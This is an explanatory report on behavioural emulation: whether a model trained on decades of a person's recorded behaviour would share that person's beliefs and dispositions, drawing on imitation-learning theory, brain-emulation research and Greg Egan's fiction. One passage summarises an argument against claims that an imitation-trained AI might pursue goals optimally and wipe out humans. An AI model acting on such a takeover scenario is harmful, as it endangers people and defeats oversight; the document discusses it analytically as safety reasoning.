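# Would a model trained on a person's behaviour share that person's beliefs and dispositions?

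## What is being proposed?

Behavioural emulation is a proposed way of copying a human mind. Engineers would record what one person sees, hears, says and does over many years, then train a machine-learning model on the recordings until it predicts that person's behaviour. They would not need a map of the brain. In this report, "the person" is the human being modelled, "the record" is the data, and "the copy" is the trained model. People disagree about how much the copy would share with the person. It might pick up only their habits, or it might also have their beliefs and react as they would in situations they never faced.

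A short exchange from 2023 on the forum LessWrong contains most of the arguments. It began in March, when the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb (2023) argued in *We have to Upgrade* that humans will lose control of advanced AI unless they first raise their own intelligence, chiefly by connecting brains to computers. He mentioned uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, only as a more distant possibility. A commenter on the post thought there might be a shortcut.

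The commenter guessed that people are fairly simple to encode, with modest amounts of low-resolution memory and with motives that nearly everyone shares in different strengths. If so, one could take a "skeleton AI", feed it constant video for 10 to 20 years, and train it to predict the person better and better. The commenter expected this to produce an AI with "almost exactly the same beliefs and behaviours" as the person, without anyone having to cut up a brain. The commenter didn't specify what the skeleton would contain, but the remark about shared motives suggests a general model of human beings to which training adds the individual's particulars. The commenter chose 10 to 20 years as roughly the time that neurons last before replacement. Most neurons in the cortex actually last a lifetime, but the proposal does not depend on this mistake.

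Another commenter replied that this was the premise of Greg Egan's "Jewel" stories, and that it was wrong for three reasons. Someone who has never seen a spider will still be afraid of the first one they see, because humans are born with that fear. Someone who keeps a memory private for many years probably reveals too little of it in their behaviour for anyone to reconstruct it in detail. And a human in a box with no input or output would have plenty of inner life but no behaviour to infer it from.

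*Behavior Cloning for Alignment & Immortality*, another forum post, makes the same proposal. It suggests collecting huge amounts of first-person video and presents the resulting imitations as a possible alternative to cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later.

### Scanning the brain instead

The better-known plan for copying a mind is whole-brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, described it as scanning the structure of a particular brain and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. On their account, engineers would need an inventory of the brain's parts and connections, and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next, but they would not need to understand how the brain produces thought. The consensus at a 2007 workshop in Oxford was that the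 scan would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

Such an electron microscope scan shows which neurons connect to which, but little about the molecules that determine how strongly a connection acts or how readily a cell fires. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains this limitation. Modellers can estimate these properties by fitting their models to recordings of living neurons. Where they have no recordings, they must guess from structure alone, which leaves many values uncertain. The method is also far from mapping a whole human brain. In 2025, complete wiring diagrams existed only for small organisms such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest human sample at that resolution was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

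Behavioural emulation starts from a record of what reached the person's senses and what the person then did. Training produces a model that links the two, but the model's internal workings need not resemble the person's own.

Sandberg and Bostrom have a compact way of stating the difference. Let *x* be the inner state of a system, *I* its input and *O* its output, so that

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

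Here *f* is the rule that takes the system from one inner state to the next, and *g* is the rule that turns an inner state into outward behaviour. A second system simulates the first if, from a matching starting state, the same inputs give the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if it also has the same *f*, allowing for a relabelling of the states. By these definitions, behavioural emulation can guarantee only a simulation, despite its name. A trained model could in principle arrive at something like the person's *f*, but training checks only the outputs, *O*.

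Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the point with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but they argue that it would probably fail in novel situations, because a diary contains far less information than is needed to specify the brain that wrote it. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent one, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Their argument rests on the quantity of information, and they report no experiment to support it. Twenty years of video would also hold vastly more information than a diary, so the proposal's supporters can say that the diary model fails for lack of data. The reply about private memories is meant to apply no matter how much video is recorded.

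### How imitation learning works

The commenter with the skeleton AI named no training method. The obvious candidate is imitation learning, which trains a model to give the same outputs as a demonstrator in the same circumstances. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats the demonstrator's conduct as a set of worked examples, each pairing a situation with the action that followed. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds two assumptions: that the demonstrator acts optimally, and that one can infer the correct action for any situation from the demonstrations. A robot builder wants an optimal demonstrator, but a copy of a person should reproduce the bad decisions along with the good ones. Behavioural emulation can therefore drop the first assumption, though it can't as easily drop the second.

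Training goes through the record moment by moment. At each moment the model receives a history of what the person has sensed and done so far, and computes a probability for every action that might come next. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) describes the method for a set of K possible actions, in which case the network outputs K probabilities that add up to one. The training program then looks up what the person did and computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that action. The penalty is zero if that probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The network's predictions depend on a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, and the program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. It repeats this over the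 whole record, usually many times.

The quantity that training reduces is the average penalty. In the form that *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives, with a history *h* in place of that survey's momentary state, it is

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_k \mid h_k),$$

where π is the model, *a*ₖ is what the person did at moment *k*, *h*ₖ is the history up to that moment, and *N* is the number of moments. Someone awake for 16 hours a day lives through about 420 million waking seconds in 20 years, so at one action per second *N* would be about 420 million. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) shows for the case of two actions that minimising this penalty comes to the same thing as choosing the model under which the observed actions were most probable.

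For example, suppose the person drinks either coffee or tea at breakfast, and nothing in the record indicates which they will choose on a given morning. An untrained model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the person drinks coffee, the penalty is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The penalty would have been 0.11 if the model had given coffee a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it had given coffee 0.1.

Suppose the model has a single weight *w*, and its probability for coffee is *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), so that *w* = 0 gives the even guess. After a morning with coffee, the slope of the penalty with respect to *w* is *p* − 1, here −0.5. One step of size 1 against the slope moves *w* to 0.5 and the probability of coffee to 0.62. After a morning with tea, the slope is *p*, and *w* moves back down. If the person has coffee on eight mornings out of ten, the upward and downward steps balance when 8(1 − *p*) = 2*p*, which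 gives *p* = 0.8. The average penalty there is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for an even guess. A model that put 0.99 on coffee would have an average penalty of 0.93, because its penalty on the two tea mornings would be so large.

So training moves the model's predictions towards the frequencies in the person's behaviour, without necessarily learning the reason behind them. If the person drinks tea after a bad night's sleep, but the record doesn't include how they slept, the model's predicted probability will stay at 0.8 however long the training lasts.

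*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) invokes a standard mathematical guarantee that the model's behaviour converges on the demonstrator's as the data grow, provided that the demonstrator is among the models that training could have chosen. That is a large assumption when the demonstrator is a human being. The guarantee also covers only the situations that the demonstrator tends to meet. The formula sums only over moments in the record, so two models that agree on all of those moments receive the same penalty even if they disagree everywhere else. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) states that behavioural cloning therefore provides no information about what the demonstrator would do in states that are absent from the demonstrations.

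The gap can widen once the copy starts to act for itself, because each action affects the next situation. An odd remark to a friend may begin a conversation unlike any the person ever had. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers imitation learning among other methods, warns for this reason that low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success in use. But it attributes such failures to causes such as poor data coverage, short histories and training choices, rather than to supervised learning itself. This is somewhat encouraging for behavioural emulation, because a broader record might narrow the gap, and so might a skeleton that already contained a good deal about how people behave.

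### Beliefs and dispositions

To believe something is to take it to be true, for example that the shop shuts at six or that one's brother is honest. People hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them, and never voice many of them. A disposition is what someone would do, feel or think in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever occur. For example, a man who never boards a submarine may still be someone who would panic in one.

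The record contains only what the person did, but a disposition also covers what they would have done in other situations. Even a long record would omit most situations. If each one is described by just 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether the person is alone, indoors or hungry, there are over a billion combinations. That is more than twice the number of waking seconds in 20 years, so a person who met a new combination every second would still miss most of them in that time. The copy must therefore generalise to unrecorded situations, meaning kinds of circumstance that do not appear in the record.

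The proposal could still work, because most of those combinations differ in ways that hardly matter. Someone who has been polite to a thousand strangers will probably be polite to the next one, whether or not it is raining. The proposal relies here on the guess that humans are simple to encode. If a fairly small number of regularities produce most of what a person does, a long record could be enough to identify them, and the copy would then get unrecorded situations right as well. If instead a person has many separate tendencies that each show only in rare circumstances, the copy will miss those whose circumstances never came up, unless it learned about them from data on other people.

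### Four standards of success

People who argue about behavioural emulation often have different kinds of success in mind. At least four are in play:

1. matching recorded behaviour;
2. matching behaviour in unrecorded situations;
3. having the same beliefs;
4. being the same conscious person.

The training penalty measures how well the model matches recorded behaviour, which is a weak test on its own. A list of every history in the record, each paired with the action that followed, would pass this test perfectly but be useless for anything after the record ended.

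Unrecorded situations are much harder to check because often nobody knows what the person would have done. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a partial check, a personalised Turing test, in which acquaintances try to tell whether answers come from the person or the emulation. The test covers only the questions that acquaintances think to ask. The spider objection challenges this standard because the copy might match the person for 20 years and then pick up the spider.

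The same behaviour can also come from different beliefs. One man hands in a lost wallet because he thinks keeping it would be theft, and another because he thinks he is on camera. They look alike on the recording. On an empty street with no camera, the second man might keep the wallet, and the difference in belief would then show up in behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether such differences always show up in some situation, so that a copy that matched the person in every possible situation would share all of the person's beliefs. The unmentioned memory raises the same question, because remembering something involves believing that it happened. The human in a box is a broader objection, to any inference from behaviour to what is going on inside.

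The claim that the model would be the same conscious person goes further, and it combines two claims that Sandberg and Bostrom list separately. One is that an emulation has experiences of the same kind as the original, and the other is that it is a continuation of the original person. They set both aside as poorly understood and hard to test, and remark that it is not obvious how these criteria relate to the others. The commenter who proposed the skeleton AI called the method a form of uploading, which suggests personal survival, but the prediction was about beliefs and behaviours.

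This report covers the first three standards: recorded behaviour, unrecorded situations and belief. Asking whether a copy would agree with a person about politics, remember the same holidays and flinch at the same things does not require deciding whether the copy is conscious or whether the person lives on in it. Consciousness and survival matter here only where an argument about belief depends on them.

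## What happens in Greg Egan's Jewel stories?

The LessWrong commenter who objected to the skeleton AI called it the premise of the "Jewel" stories by Greg Egan, an Australian science-fiction writer. The jewel is a computer that sits inside a person's skull for years and learns to imitate the brain beside it. Like the skeleton AI, it is trained and needs no brain scan. But the jewel learns from different data, which changes how well the three objections apply to it.

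### The jewel and its teacher

The narrator of *Learning to Be Me* (1990) is six when his parents tell him about the jewel in his head. Its proper name is the Ndoli Device, but its inventor called it "the dual", which people misheard as "jewel". It contains a neural network, a web of simple switches whose settings can change through training. The jewel receives everything the brain receives, from all five senses and from the chemical messages in the blood. It has its own thoughts and intentions but no control over the body.

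A second device, the teacher, trains the jewel. It reads the brain's activity through a fine golden web in the tissue and constantly compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's. Whenever they differ, it makes small changes to the jewel until it finds the ones that would have made the jewel's thought correct. Behavioural cloning also makes small adjustments to reduce prediction errors, but it trains the model to match what the person did rather than what they thought.

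The teacher doesn't read every neuron, because that would take too much wiring and produce too much data. In the story, a theorem shows that sampling certain critical neurons is almost as good, with strict limits on the error, given some assumptions that seem reasonable and that nobody can disprove. The narrator, who is sixteen and in love, doesn't want to believe that a machine could feel as he does, so he decides that the difference between human and machine must lie in that small error. His girlfriend Eva asks whether a jewel with half the error would be halfway human, and adds that people lose thousands of neurons a day anyway. He then argues that far more goes on inside living neurons than inside the jewel's optical switches, so a device that copies only their firing might leave out whatever consciousness needs. He accepts that no outside observer could tell a human from a machine.

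Most people "switch" in their early thirties, before the brain starts to decline. Surgeons connect the jewel to the body in the brain's place and turn off the teacher. For a week, a computer compares the signals the jewel sends to the body with those the brain would have sent. The surgeons then remove the brain and fill the space with a spongy tissue that cannot think. The narrator's parents switched when he was eleven, and he had noticed no change in them by the time they told him three years later.

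### The teacher fails

As a young man he agrees to switch on the same day as his wife, Daphne, but runs away from the hospital at the last minute. She switches, and later writes to him that she is exactly the person she has always been. This can't comfort him, because her jewel has spent decades learning to say what she would say.

At 28 he books the operation. Two months before the date, he is shopping for groceries on a screen and decides to order apples, but his finger presses the key for the next item. His body has stopped obeying him. It takes the train to the beach and goes for a swim, as he had planned, while he looks on in terror. He assumes at first that the jewel has taken over. Then he remembers that it can't do so without surgery, and realises that he is the jewel. The teacher has broken down, and his wishes had matched the body's movements only because the teacher kept correcting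 him.

From this point there are two minds. The man meets a woman called Cathy on the beach that day and soon believes that he loves her. The jewel sees and hears her through the same eyes and ears but feels nothing for her, because the jewel is preoccupied with its own survival. If the hospital's computer detects a mismatch after the switch, the jewel expects the engineers to restart the teacher, whose corrections would erase its present self. It regards this as murder.

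Little of the difference between the jewel and the man comes from faulty copying. The first discrepancy is a minor one about apples, and the two diverge afterwards because one can move and the other can't. Even a perfect copy would drift away from the original once their experiences differed, so two minds can have the same dispositions and still be in very different states. The jewel assumes that the man shares his dispositions when he predicts that the man will panic, just as he did, on finding that the body no longer obeys. Nobody in the story can check this prediction, because the man can't make himself heard after the switch.

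In hospital the jewel sweats and trembles, certain that he has given himself away, yet nobody intervenes and the surgeons remove the brain on schedule. He reasons that jewels don't simulate the death of neurons, so a jewel without a teacher must eventually diverge from its brain. The designers presumably limited the time without a teacher to a week because mismatches would be rare in so short a period, but with a quarter of a million people switching every day, some would still occur. A hospital that found one could restart the teacher and face a lawsuit from a traumatised patient, or it could delete the records and destroy the brain. If he is right, a successful check is very weak evidence that the copy is accurate.

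His idea of who he is has changed by then. At fourteen he had decided that a perfectly synchronised brain and jewel were one person with a spare part, like someone with two kidneys. After the breakdown he dates his separate existence from the moment they diverged. At the end he has left Cathy and thinks of the dead man as a "pale, insubstantial shadow". He grants that his own mind was modelled on the man's, but says he has no way of knowing whether the man's inner life was anything like his, the same doubt he had once had about jewels.

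The breakdown also complicates the idea of sharing a belief. For 28 years the man and the jewel both believed, in effect, "I am moving this hand", but only the man was right. Two minds can therefore have the same thoughts while one of them is mistaken, because some beliefs are about the one who holds them.

Readers noticed that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had written a similar story, "Where Am I?" (1978). In *Did Egan plagarize Daniel Dennett?*, a thread on an internet discussion group, Straight (1998) listed what the stories have in common. In both, a computer model of a brain receives the same sensations as the brain and believes that it controls the body, until a momentary difference makes the two diverge permanently. Egan replied the next day that he had read the anthology *The Mind's I* in the early 1980s, so he must have read Dennett's piece in it, but that he had forgotten it and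 had not modelled his story on it. If he had remembered it, he added, he probably wouldn't have written "Learning to Be Me" at all. Dennett's scientists reproduce the workings of the brain directly in a computer, whereas Egan's jewel has to learn them.

### Training on thoughts and training on behaviour

The 2023 exchange omits the most important difference between the jewel and the skeleton AI. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, a video record contains a person's input, *I*, and output, *O*, while the teacher also has samples of the inner state, *x*. Nearly all the data in twenty years of video describes the person's surroundings. Only the actions, about 420 million of them at one a second, carry information about the person's inner state. Egan doesn't say how many neurons the teacher samples, but if it read a million of them once a second, it would collect 420 million readings in seven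 minutes. Many would be redundant, because neurons often fire together. But the teacher would still collect readings while the person daydreamed in a chair, when a camera would record only someone sitting.

This largely answers the objection about private memories. A woman who never mentions a childhood accident will still sometimes think of it, and each time she does, the teacher can correct the jewel's errors. The jewel also received the same sensations as she did during the accident. A memory she never recalls is less certain to match, because the teacher has no chance to check whether the jewel stored it in the same way.

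A human in a box, with no input or output, would go on thinking. The teacher trains the jewel to match the person's thoughts, so this case is not a great difficulty either, at least for whether the jewel shares the person's beliefs. Whether the jewel would feel anything is a further question, and the narrator lies awake at night worrying about it.

The jewel's access to the blood's chemistry also helps, because it would detect at least some of the chemical signals that go with hunger or a bad night's sleep, which a camera may miss.

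If someone never meets a spider or thinks about one, their fear of spiders produces no activity for the teacher to compare. A jewel without the fear would make no errors, so the teacher would not correct it. The jewel might have the fear anyway, perhaps because its makers gave every jewel the ordinary human reactions to begin with, or because the same neurons take part in other fears that did arise. Egan doesn't describe what a jewel contains before training. Reading thoughts gives far more data about mental activity than recording behaviour does, but neither record includes a reaction that has never occurred.

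### Knowing someone from the outside

The narrator of "Learning to Be Me" doubts whether a machine can have an inner life. *Closer* (Egan, 1992) extends that doubt to everyone. Michael, the narrator, received his jewel shortly after birth and switched at eighteen without worrying, because he had always thought of himself as the jewel. But he is troubled that he can't imagine being Sian, the woman he lives with. He thinks talking doesn't help, because people learn words such as "love" and "anger" from outward circumstances and actions, so using them in the same way proves only that two people share definitions. In his world, software with no awareness writes books that have moved him deeply. He thinks that even if he could anticipate Sian's every word and decision, he still wouldn't know what it was like to be her for one moment with her eyes closed.

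Jewels let people change bodies, and the couple try this first. They swap for three months, then both live in copies of Sian's body, then both in copies of Michael's. Michael finds out what it is like for him to have a woman's body, which tells him little about what it was like for Sian. They then pay to take part in an experiment run by Craig Bentley, who studies jewels as neurologists once studied brains. He connects their jewels and spends ten minutes giving Michael and Sian access to each other's memories. Over another ten minutes, he moves both personalities to a point in between. The two jewels then have the same connections with the same strengths, and he puts them in the same momentary state. Michael and Sian wake in identical robot bodies and spend eight hours alone in identical rooms.

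The merged person remembers being both Michael and Sian but still can't answer Michael's question. The memories of being Sian may be only a very detailed description, no more revealing than words. If her experience had been quite unlike his, remembering it might have recast it in familiar terms. The best argument against this worry is one Michael had thought of years earlier. All jewels use the same hardware and are organised on the same principles, so it would be far-fetched to suppose that their experiences are radically different. Michael inferred this from how minds are built, and he could not have inferred it from watching Sian, however long he watched.

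The experiment is much more successful at revealing what the couple believe about each other. All their white lies and resentments come out, including many that had stayed hidden through years of living together. Michael and Sian understand each other completely afterwards, and they separate within a week. Sian had always wanted a partner she could not fully know, and Michael discovers that he now wants the same. Bentley had promised to restore their personalities and leave only the memories of the experiment. But during the merger, the couple had wondered whether the two could be separated, since a neural network has no sharp boundary between stored data and program. If they are right, it may be impossible to copy someone's memories without also copying some of their dispositions.

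Anyone who thinks behaviour is enough could reply that Sian and Michael were poor observers of each other. They forgot things, missed signs, and had reasons not to look too closely. A model trained on every video recording of either of them might have detected the resentments. But it would not have shown what it was like to be Sian any better than Bentley's experiment did.

### Side-loading in *Zendegi*

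Egan's novel *Zendegi* (2010) has no jewels, but its method of copying people is closer to the skeleton AI. In a scene on Egan's page about the novel, Nasim Golestani, an Iranian scientist working in the United States, simulates the parts of a finch's brain that produce its song. The simulated brain waves do not exactly match those of any recorded bird, but their statistics fall within the normal range for finches. Similarly, a model that has learned only about people in general would have plausible expectations about a new individual, sometimes called a population prior, but they would not be specific to that person.

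Fifteen years later Nasim is in Tehran, running a virtual world called Zendegi, and needs more lifelike characters to keep ahead of her competitors. The Human Connectome Project, which she once hoped to join, has published a map of the human brain based on scans of thousands of organ donors. She uses it to develop "side-loading", which a commenter on Hacker News summarises as taking a generic model of the brain and fine-tuning it on one person's responses. She first succeeds with the captain of Iran's football team, who replays matches in his head while an MRI scanner records his brain activity. The resulting "proxy" has his skills on the pitch. As a reviewer in the online magazine Strange Horizons points out, it does not have his personality, because his legal agreement rules that out and the technology is nowhere near good enough to copy it.

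Martin Seymour wants much more from the same technology. He is a widowed Australian journalist in Tehran who is dying of cancer, and he asks Nasim for a proxy that can help raise his young son, Javeed. She scans Martin's brain while prompting him with images and memories. To test the proxy, Martin enters the virtual world disguised as Javeed and misbehaves on purpose. The proxy overreacts so badly that he is appalled, according to *Egan* (2022), an essay on the novel from the blog Logos con carne.

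Martin's test is stricter than asking friends whether a copy sounds right. He knows better than anyone how he would want to treat his son, and he chooses a situation where the wrong reaction would do harm. The proxy could have answered many questions about his life correctly and still failed this test. The test also shows how little the success with the footballer proved, since a proxy can reproduce a skill without having the judgement a parent needs.

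After Martin's death, Nasim turns against the project. She still thinks copying a complete person would be a worthy aim, but she decides it is wrong to make a mutilated part of one. Egan closes the book with the advice "If you want to make it human, make it whole." Nasim objects to making partial minds that might be conscious, and she would still object if the proxy had been good with children.

Egan's interviews suggest why he let the proxy fail. He told Marisa O'Keeffe (1998) that copying a person from a scan would require finding trillions of connections between neurons and measuring their strength, and perhaps also finding out which genes were active in each cell. He called MRI much too crude for this. Nasim has to fill the gaps in Martin's scans from a map of other people's brains. But Egan also told David Conyers (2009) that while expecting uploading within a hundred years might be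 absurd, it was just as absurd to imagine humans flourishing for ten thousand years without achieving that or something better.

Both the jewel and the proxies learn from activity inside the brain. Egan comes closer to a copy made from behaviour in "A Kidnapping" (1995), which belongs to neither series. Criminals demand a ransom from a man for a digital copy of his wife, whose brain has never been scanned. They made the copy from his memories of her. He pays, even though he can't tell how much of her is there, because any test he could think of would draw on the same memories. Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal to let acquaintances examine an emulation has the same weakness if the emulation is built mostly from what acquaintances saw.

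### What the stories take for granted

Fiction is a good way to find out which assumptions an argument depends on, because an author can change one assumption at a time and follow the consequences. When Egan switches off the teacher, we see that 28 years of agreement between brain and jewel did not show that they would agree without correction. If someone reports that a copy has matched a person for years, readers should ask how long it would keep matching if left uncorrected.

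A story can't show that the training would work. The jewel matches the brain because Egan wrote that it does, and he invented the theorem about critical neurons. Karen Burnham, an engineer who has worked with neural networks, praised the consistency of "Learning to Be Me" when she wrote in Strange Horizons that it makes perfect sense to a reader who grants the necessary advances in technology. The story's narrator learns in a course that feedback can make a sufficiently flexible network mimic almost any system without explaining how that system works. This is a reasonable account of what networks can represent, but it leaves open whether a feasible amount of training would produce the right network, and whether that network would keep matching a person in circumstances the training had not covered. Egan told Conyers that he is almost never trying to map out the future when he writes.

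At least one early reader drew a conclusion that goes beyond the stories. Sullivan (1997), in *neurochip; LIT*, a post to a mailing list, welcomed the jewel as a new route to uploading, by imitation instead of scanning. He wondered how anyone would measure all the activity inside a brain, since so little of it reaches the outside, but suggested that this might be unnecessary. He wrote that if a jewel matched a person's physical and verbal output for ten years, one might presume that the two were alike internally. He gave no argument for this, but the skeleton AI depends on the same presumption, and it would have no teacher to correct its thoughts.

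## Why might a record of behaviour be enough?

Unlike Sullivan and the commenter with the skeleton AI, some people give reasons to expect that a copy which matches someone's behaviour will also be like them inside. The most direct reason is that predicting someone well is hard without modelling what makes them act.

### Modelling what makes someone act

Suppose a man snaps at his colleagues on some afternoons. A crude model learns how often he does it. A better model learns that he does it after skipping lunch, or when a certain manager has been in the room. A model that tracks something like hunger and something like resentment will do better still, because these also affect how early he goes home and how he words his emails that evening. One cause affects many actions, so a model that represents the cause lowers its penalty on all of them.

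Representing a person's beliefs can help a model predict his behaviour in the same way. Suppose the man leaves for the shop at half past five because he thinks it shuts at six. If a friend tells him that it now shuts at five, a model that has only memorised when he leaves will get the next trip wrong, while a model that represents what he believes about the shop, and how much he trusts this friend, will probably get it right.

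The forum post that presented first-person video as an alternative to cryonics argues that a language model would have to be at least as intelligent as a writer to predict the writer's next words perfectly. To predict a sentence that reports the result of a calculation, for example, the model has to do the calculation or something equivalent.

A sceptic can answer that many mechanisms would produce the same behaviour, and that training might lead to any of them. Cohen and Hutter offer part of a reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which rebuts claims that an AI trained to imitate humans might wipe them out. One such claim is that the AI would learn to pursue human aims as effectively as possible, because optimal action is a simpler idea than human action. Cohen and Hutter object that a predictor has to explain all of its data. A model that predicted human behaviour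 in most contexts and perfect planning in a few would be oddly cumbersome, and if a slightly different model fitted the data better, an advanced learner would probably find it.

The same reasoning favours a model that gives the person one set of beliefs and motives over one that uses separate rules for different situations. It doesn't show that those beliefs and motives would be the person's own. Evolution and accident shaped the brain, so the mechanism in someone's head might not be the simplest one that fits twenty years of their conduct.

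Participants in the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post that proposed training computers to imitate a household of people at a keyboard, disagreed about how much of a person a predictor would have to model. One complained that the imitator would have to include every quirk, such as a picture that happens to set off an old memory, because nobody knows which details can safely be left out. Another replied that it need only model people in the situations they will actually be in. If the people are going to watch a video and say whether anything looks fishy, the predictor doesn't have to work out what they would do if put in charge of espionage. The reply was about saving effort, but it also limits the argument from causes, because training pushes a model to represent a person's motives only as far as those motives affect the record.

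### What people have in common

The skeleton AI would begin with a general model of human beings and would have to learn only how one person differs from the rest. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, an essay by the writer Gwern, argues that if engineers had already encoded an average human brain, they would need much less information than that to turn it into a particular person. The essay concludes that "beta uploading", or recreating someone from surviving records, may be more feasible than people have guessed.

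Some of the evidence that a record of behaviour might be enough is genetic. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, but one person differs from a reference genome by perhaps 5 million small mutations and 2,500 larger variants. In twin studies covering thousands of traits, genes account on average for about half of the variation between people, and a shared family environment for another 17%. Psychologists also find that traits go together, so a few scores for intelligence and personality predict a good deal about someone's education or tastes. Anecdotally, Gwern sometimes writes a long reply to an old email, then finds that he had already written one that says the same thing almost word for word.

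None of this comes close to specifying a person. Someone could know half of what makes people differ in sociability and still not know what a given woman thinks of her brother, and Gwern grants that personality scores alone are nowhere near enough. The remaining information is largely what she has learned, so the amount depends on how much people remember.

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how fast people take in lasting information and how fast they lose it. His subjects retained about 1.2 bits a second from concentrated reading and 2.3 from looking at pictures, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. At those rates, a person who forgot nothing would accumulate 1.8 or 3.4 billion bits over 70 years. Allowing for forgetting reduced the total to 1.4 billion, and a separate estimate, based on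 the information needed to know the words people know, came to half a billion. Landauer concluded that a mature adult holds around a billion bits of learned memory, which would fit into 125 megabytes.

Estimates based on the brain's physical structure are far larger. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate that specifying the strength of every connection between neurons would take about 50 terabytes. They regard this as a vast overestimate of what a brain needs to store, since everything in it must come from the genes or the senses. The whole genome holds at most 0.8 gigabytes, and a person who memorised 10 bits every second for 100 years would add less than 4 gigabytes. They concede that stimuli might shape the brain without being consciously perceived, but they have seen no convincing account of how this could add much information.

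Landauer's figure of a billion bits is smaller because it covers only what people can show that they remember, which leaves out inborn reactions. He made this limit explicit in the title of a follow-up paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Much of what the figure does include is knowledge that other people share. Gwern cites an estimate that everything a speaker knows about their language comes to about 1.5 megabytes, or 12 million bits, most of it the meanings of words. Other speakers know nearly all of this too, and a model trained on many people would already have it.

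Gwern adds that a record need not contain a cause if it contains the effects. If childhood abuse has left someone unable to form romantic relationships, the absence of relationships will be plain in the record, even if the person has forgotten the abuse. This is a good argument about dispositions but a weaker one about beliefs, because many different childhoods could have led to the same inability to form relationships.

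### A thousand lives on video

The forum post on first-person video argues that text is a poor source for learning how people think. A finished paragraph shows little of the long process that produced it, so it is compatible with many different models of the writer. Video would rule some of them out. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, a text shows some of a person's output, *O*, but hardly any of the input, *I*, that prompted it. Video shows both, such as an argument at lunch and the angry letter that followed. It also records behaviour that nobody writes down, and the post's examples include laughing at a barista's joke while ordering coffee.

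The author proposes that 1,000 volunteers wear cameras for 14 hours a day over five years. This would yield about 2,900 years of footage, compared with the roughly 200 years used to train one published video-generating model. The author estimates the cost at under 2 million dollars, or less than eight cents per hour of footage. The equipment would be simple, perhaps a small camera clipped to the shirt, with a battery and a cheap computer at the waist. The trained model would predict a volunteer's next action from everything that volunteer had recorded so far.

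Each volunteer would contribute about 25,500 hours, less than a quarter of what the skeleton AI would see in 20 years of 16-hour days. But 99.9% of the data used for any one volunteer's copy would come from the other 999 volunteers. The proposal therefore relies heavily on what people have in common, and each person's footage would mainly have to show how that person differs from the others.

One commenter, who was building a copy of himself from a very long text prompt, objected that most video is currently useless because it contains so little information for its size, and that a written description could replace it. Zheng and Meister's figures support the complaint about size. They estimate that the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 gigabits a second, while a person's behaviour contains about 10 bits a second, a ratio of more than a hundred million to one. But a written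 description contains only what the writer thought worth mentioning, and a predictor may need details the writer left out. A camera worn on the shirt also misses information, because it doesn't record the wearer's face or where they are looking.

The author also had a doubt about unrecorded situations. A brain scan would constrain a model to work as the person's brain does, whereas a model trained on behaviour could produce the right output in other ways. It might therefore think very differently from a human, and then act badly in situations unlike those in its training. The author judged this risk to be "not too great", expecting video to contain enough information to force the model towards algorithms much like the brain's. The post gives no calculation to support this, and the one available from learning theory addresses a narrower question.

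### A limit on the total error

Imagine a predictor that starts with a list of hypotheses about a person. Each hypothesis, written ν, is a complete rule that gives a probability for every action after every history. Before seeing any data, the predictor assigns each one a weight *w*ᵥ, which is larger for hypotheses that seem more plausible, and the weights add up to one. Its own prediction, ξ, is the weighted average

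$$\xi(a_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu}\,\nu(a_{1:n}),$$

where *a*₁:ₙ stands for the person's first *n* actions and ν(*a*₁:ₙ) is the probability that the hypothesis gives to all of them together, taking what the person sensed along the way as given. One obtains it by multiplying the probabilities for the separate moments.

After each action, the predictor applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that action under the hypothesis, then rescaling the weights to add up to one. Suppose two hypotheses about someone's breakfast start with equal weight, and the probability of coffee is 0.8 under the first and 0.5 under the second. After ten mornings with eight coffees and two teas, the first hypothesis has a weight of 0.87, and after a hundred mornings in the same proportion, its weight is almost one.

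Now let μ be the true rule, meaning the one that gives the person's actual probabilities, and let *w* be its starting weight. Even someone who knew μ would incur penalties, because people are not wholly predictable. In the earlier breakfast example the lowest possible average was 0.50 a morning. What matters is the excess, the predictor's penalty minus the penalty of someone who knew μ. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, sets out the limit for predicting any sequence of symbols, and the same steps work for actions that follow histories:

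$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(a_k\mid h_k)}{\xi(a_k\mid h_k)}\right]\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

As before, *a*ₖ is the action at moment *k* and *h*ₖ is the history up to that moment. The fraction compares the probabilities that the true rule and the predictor gave to the action, and its logarithm is the excess penalty. 𝔼 is the average over the lives the person might lead, weighted by their probability. The right-hand side does not depend on *n*, so the total stays under the same limit however long the record becomes.

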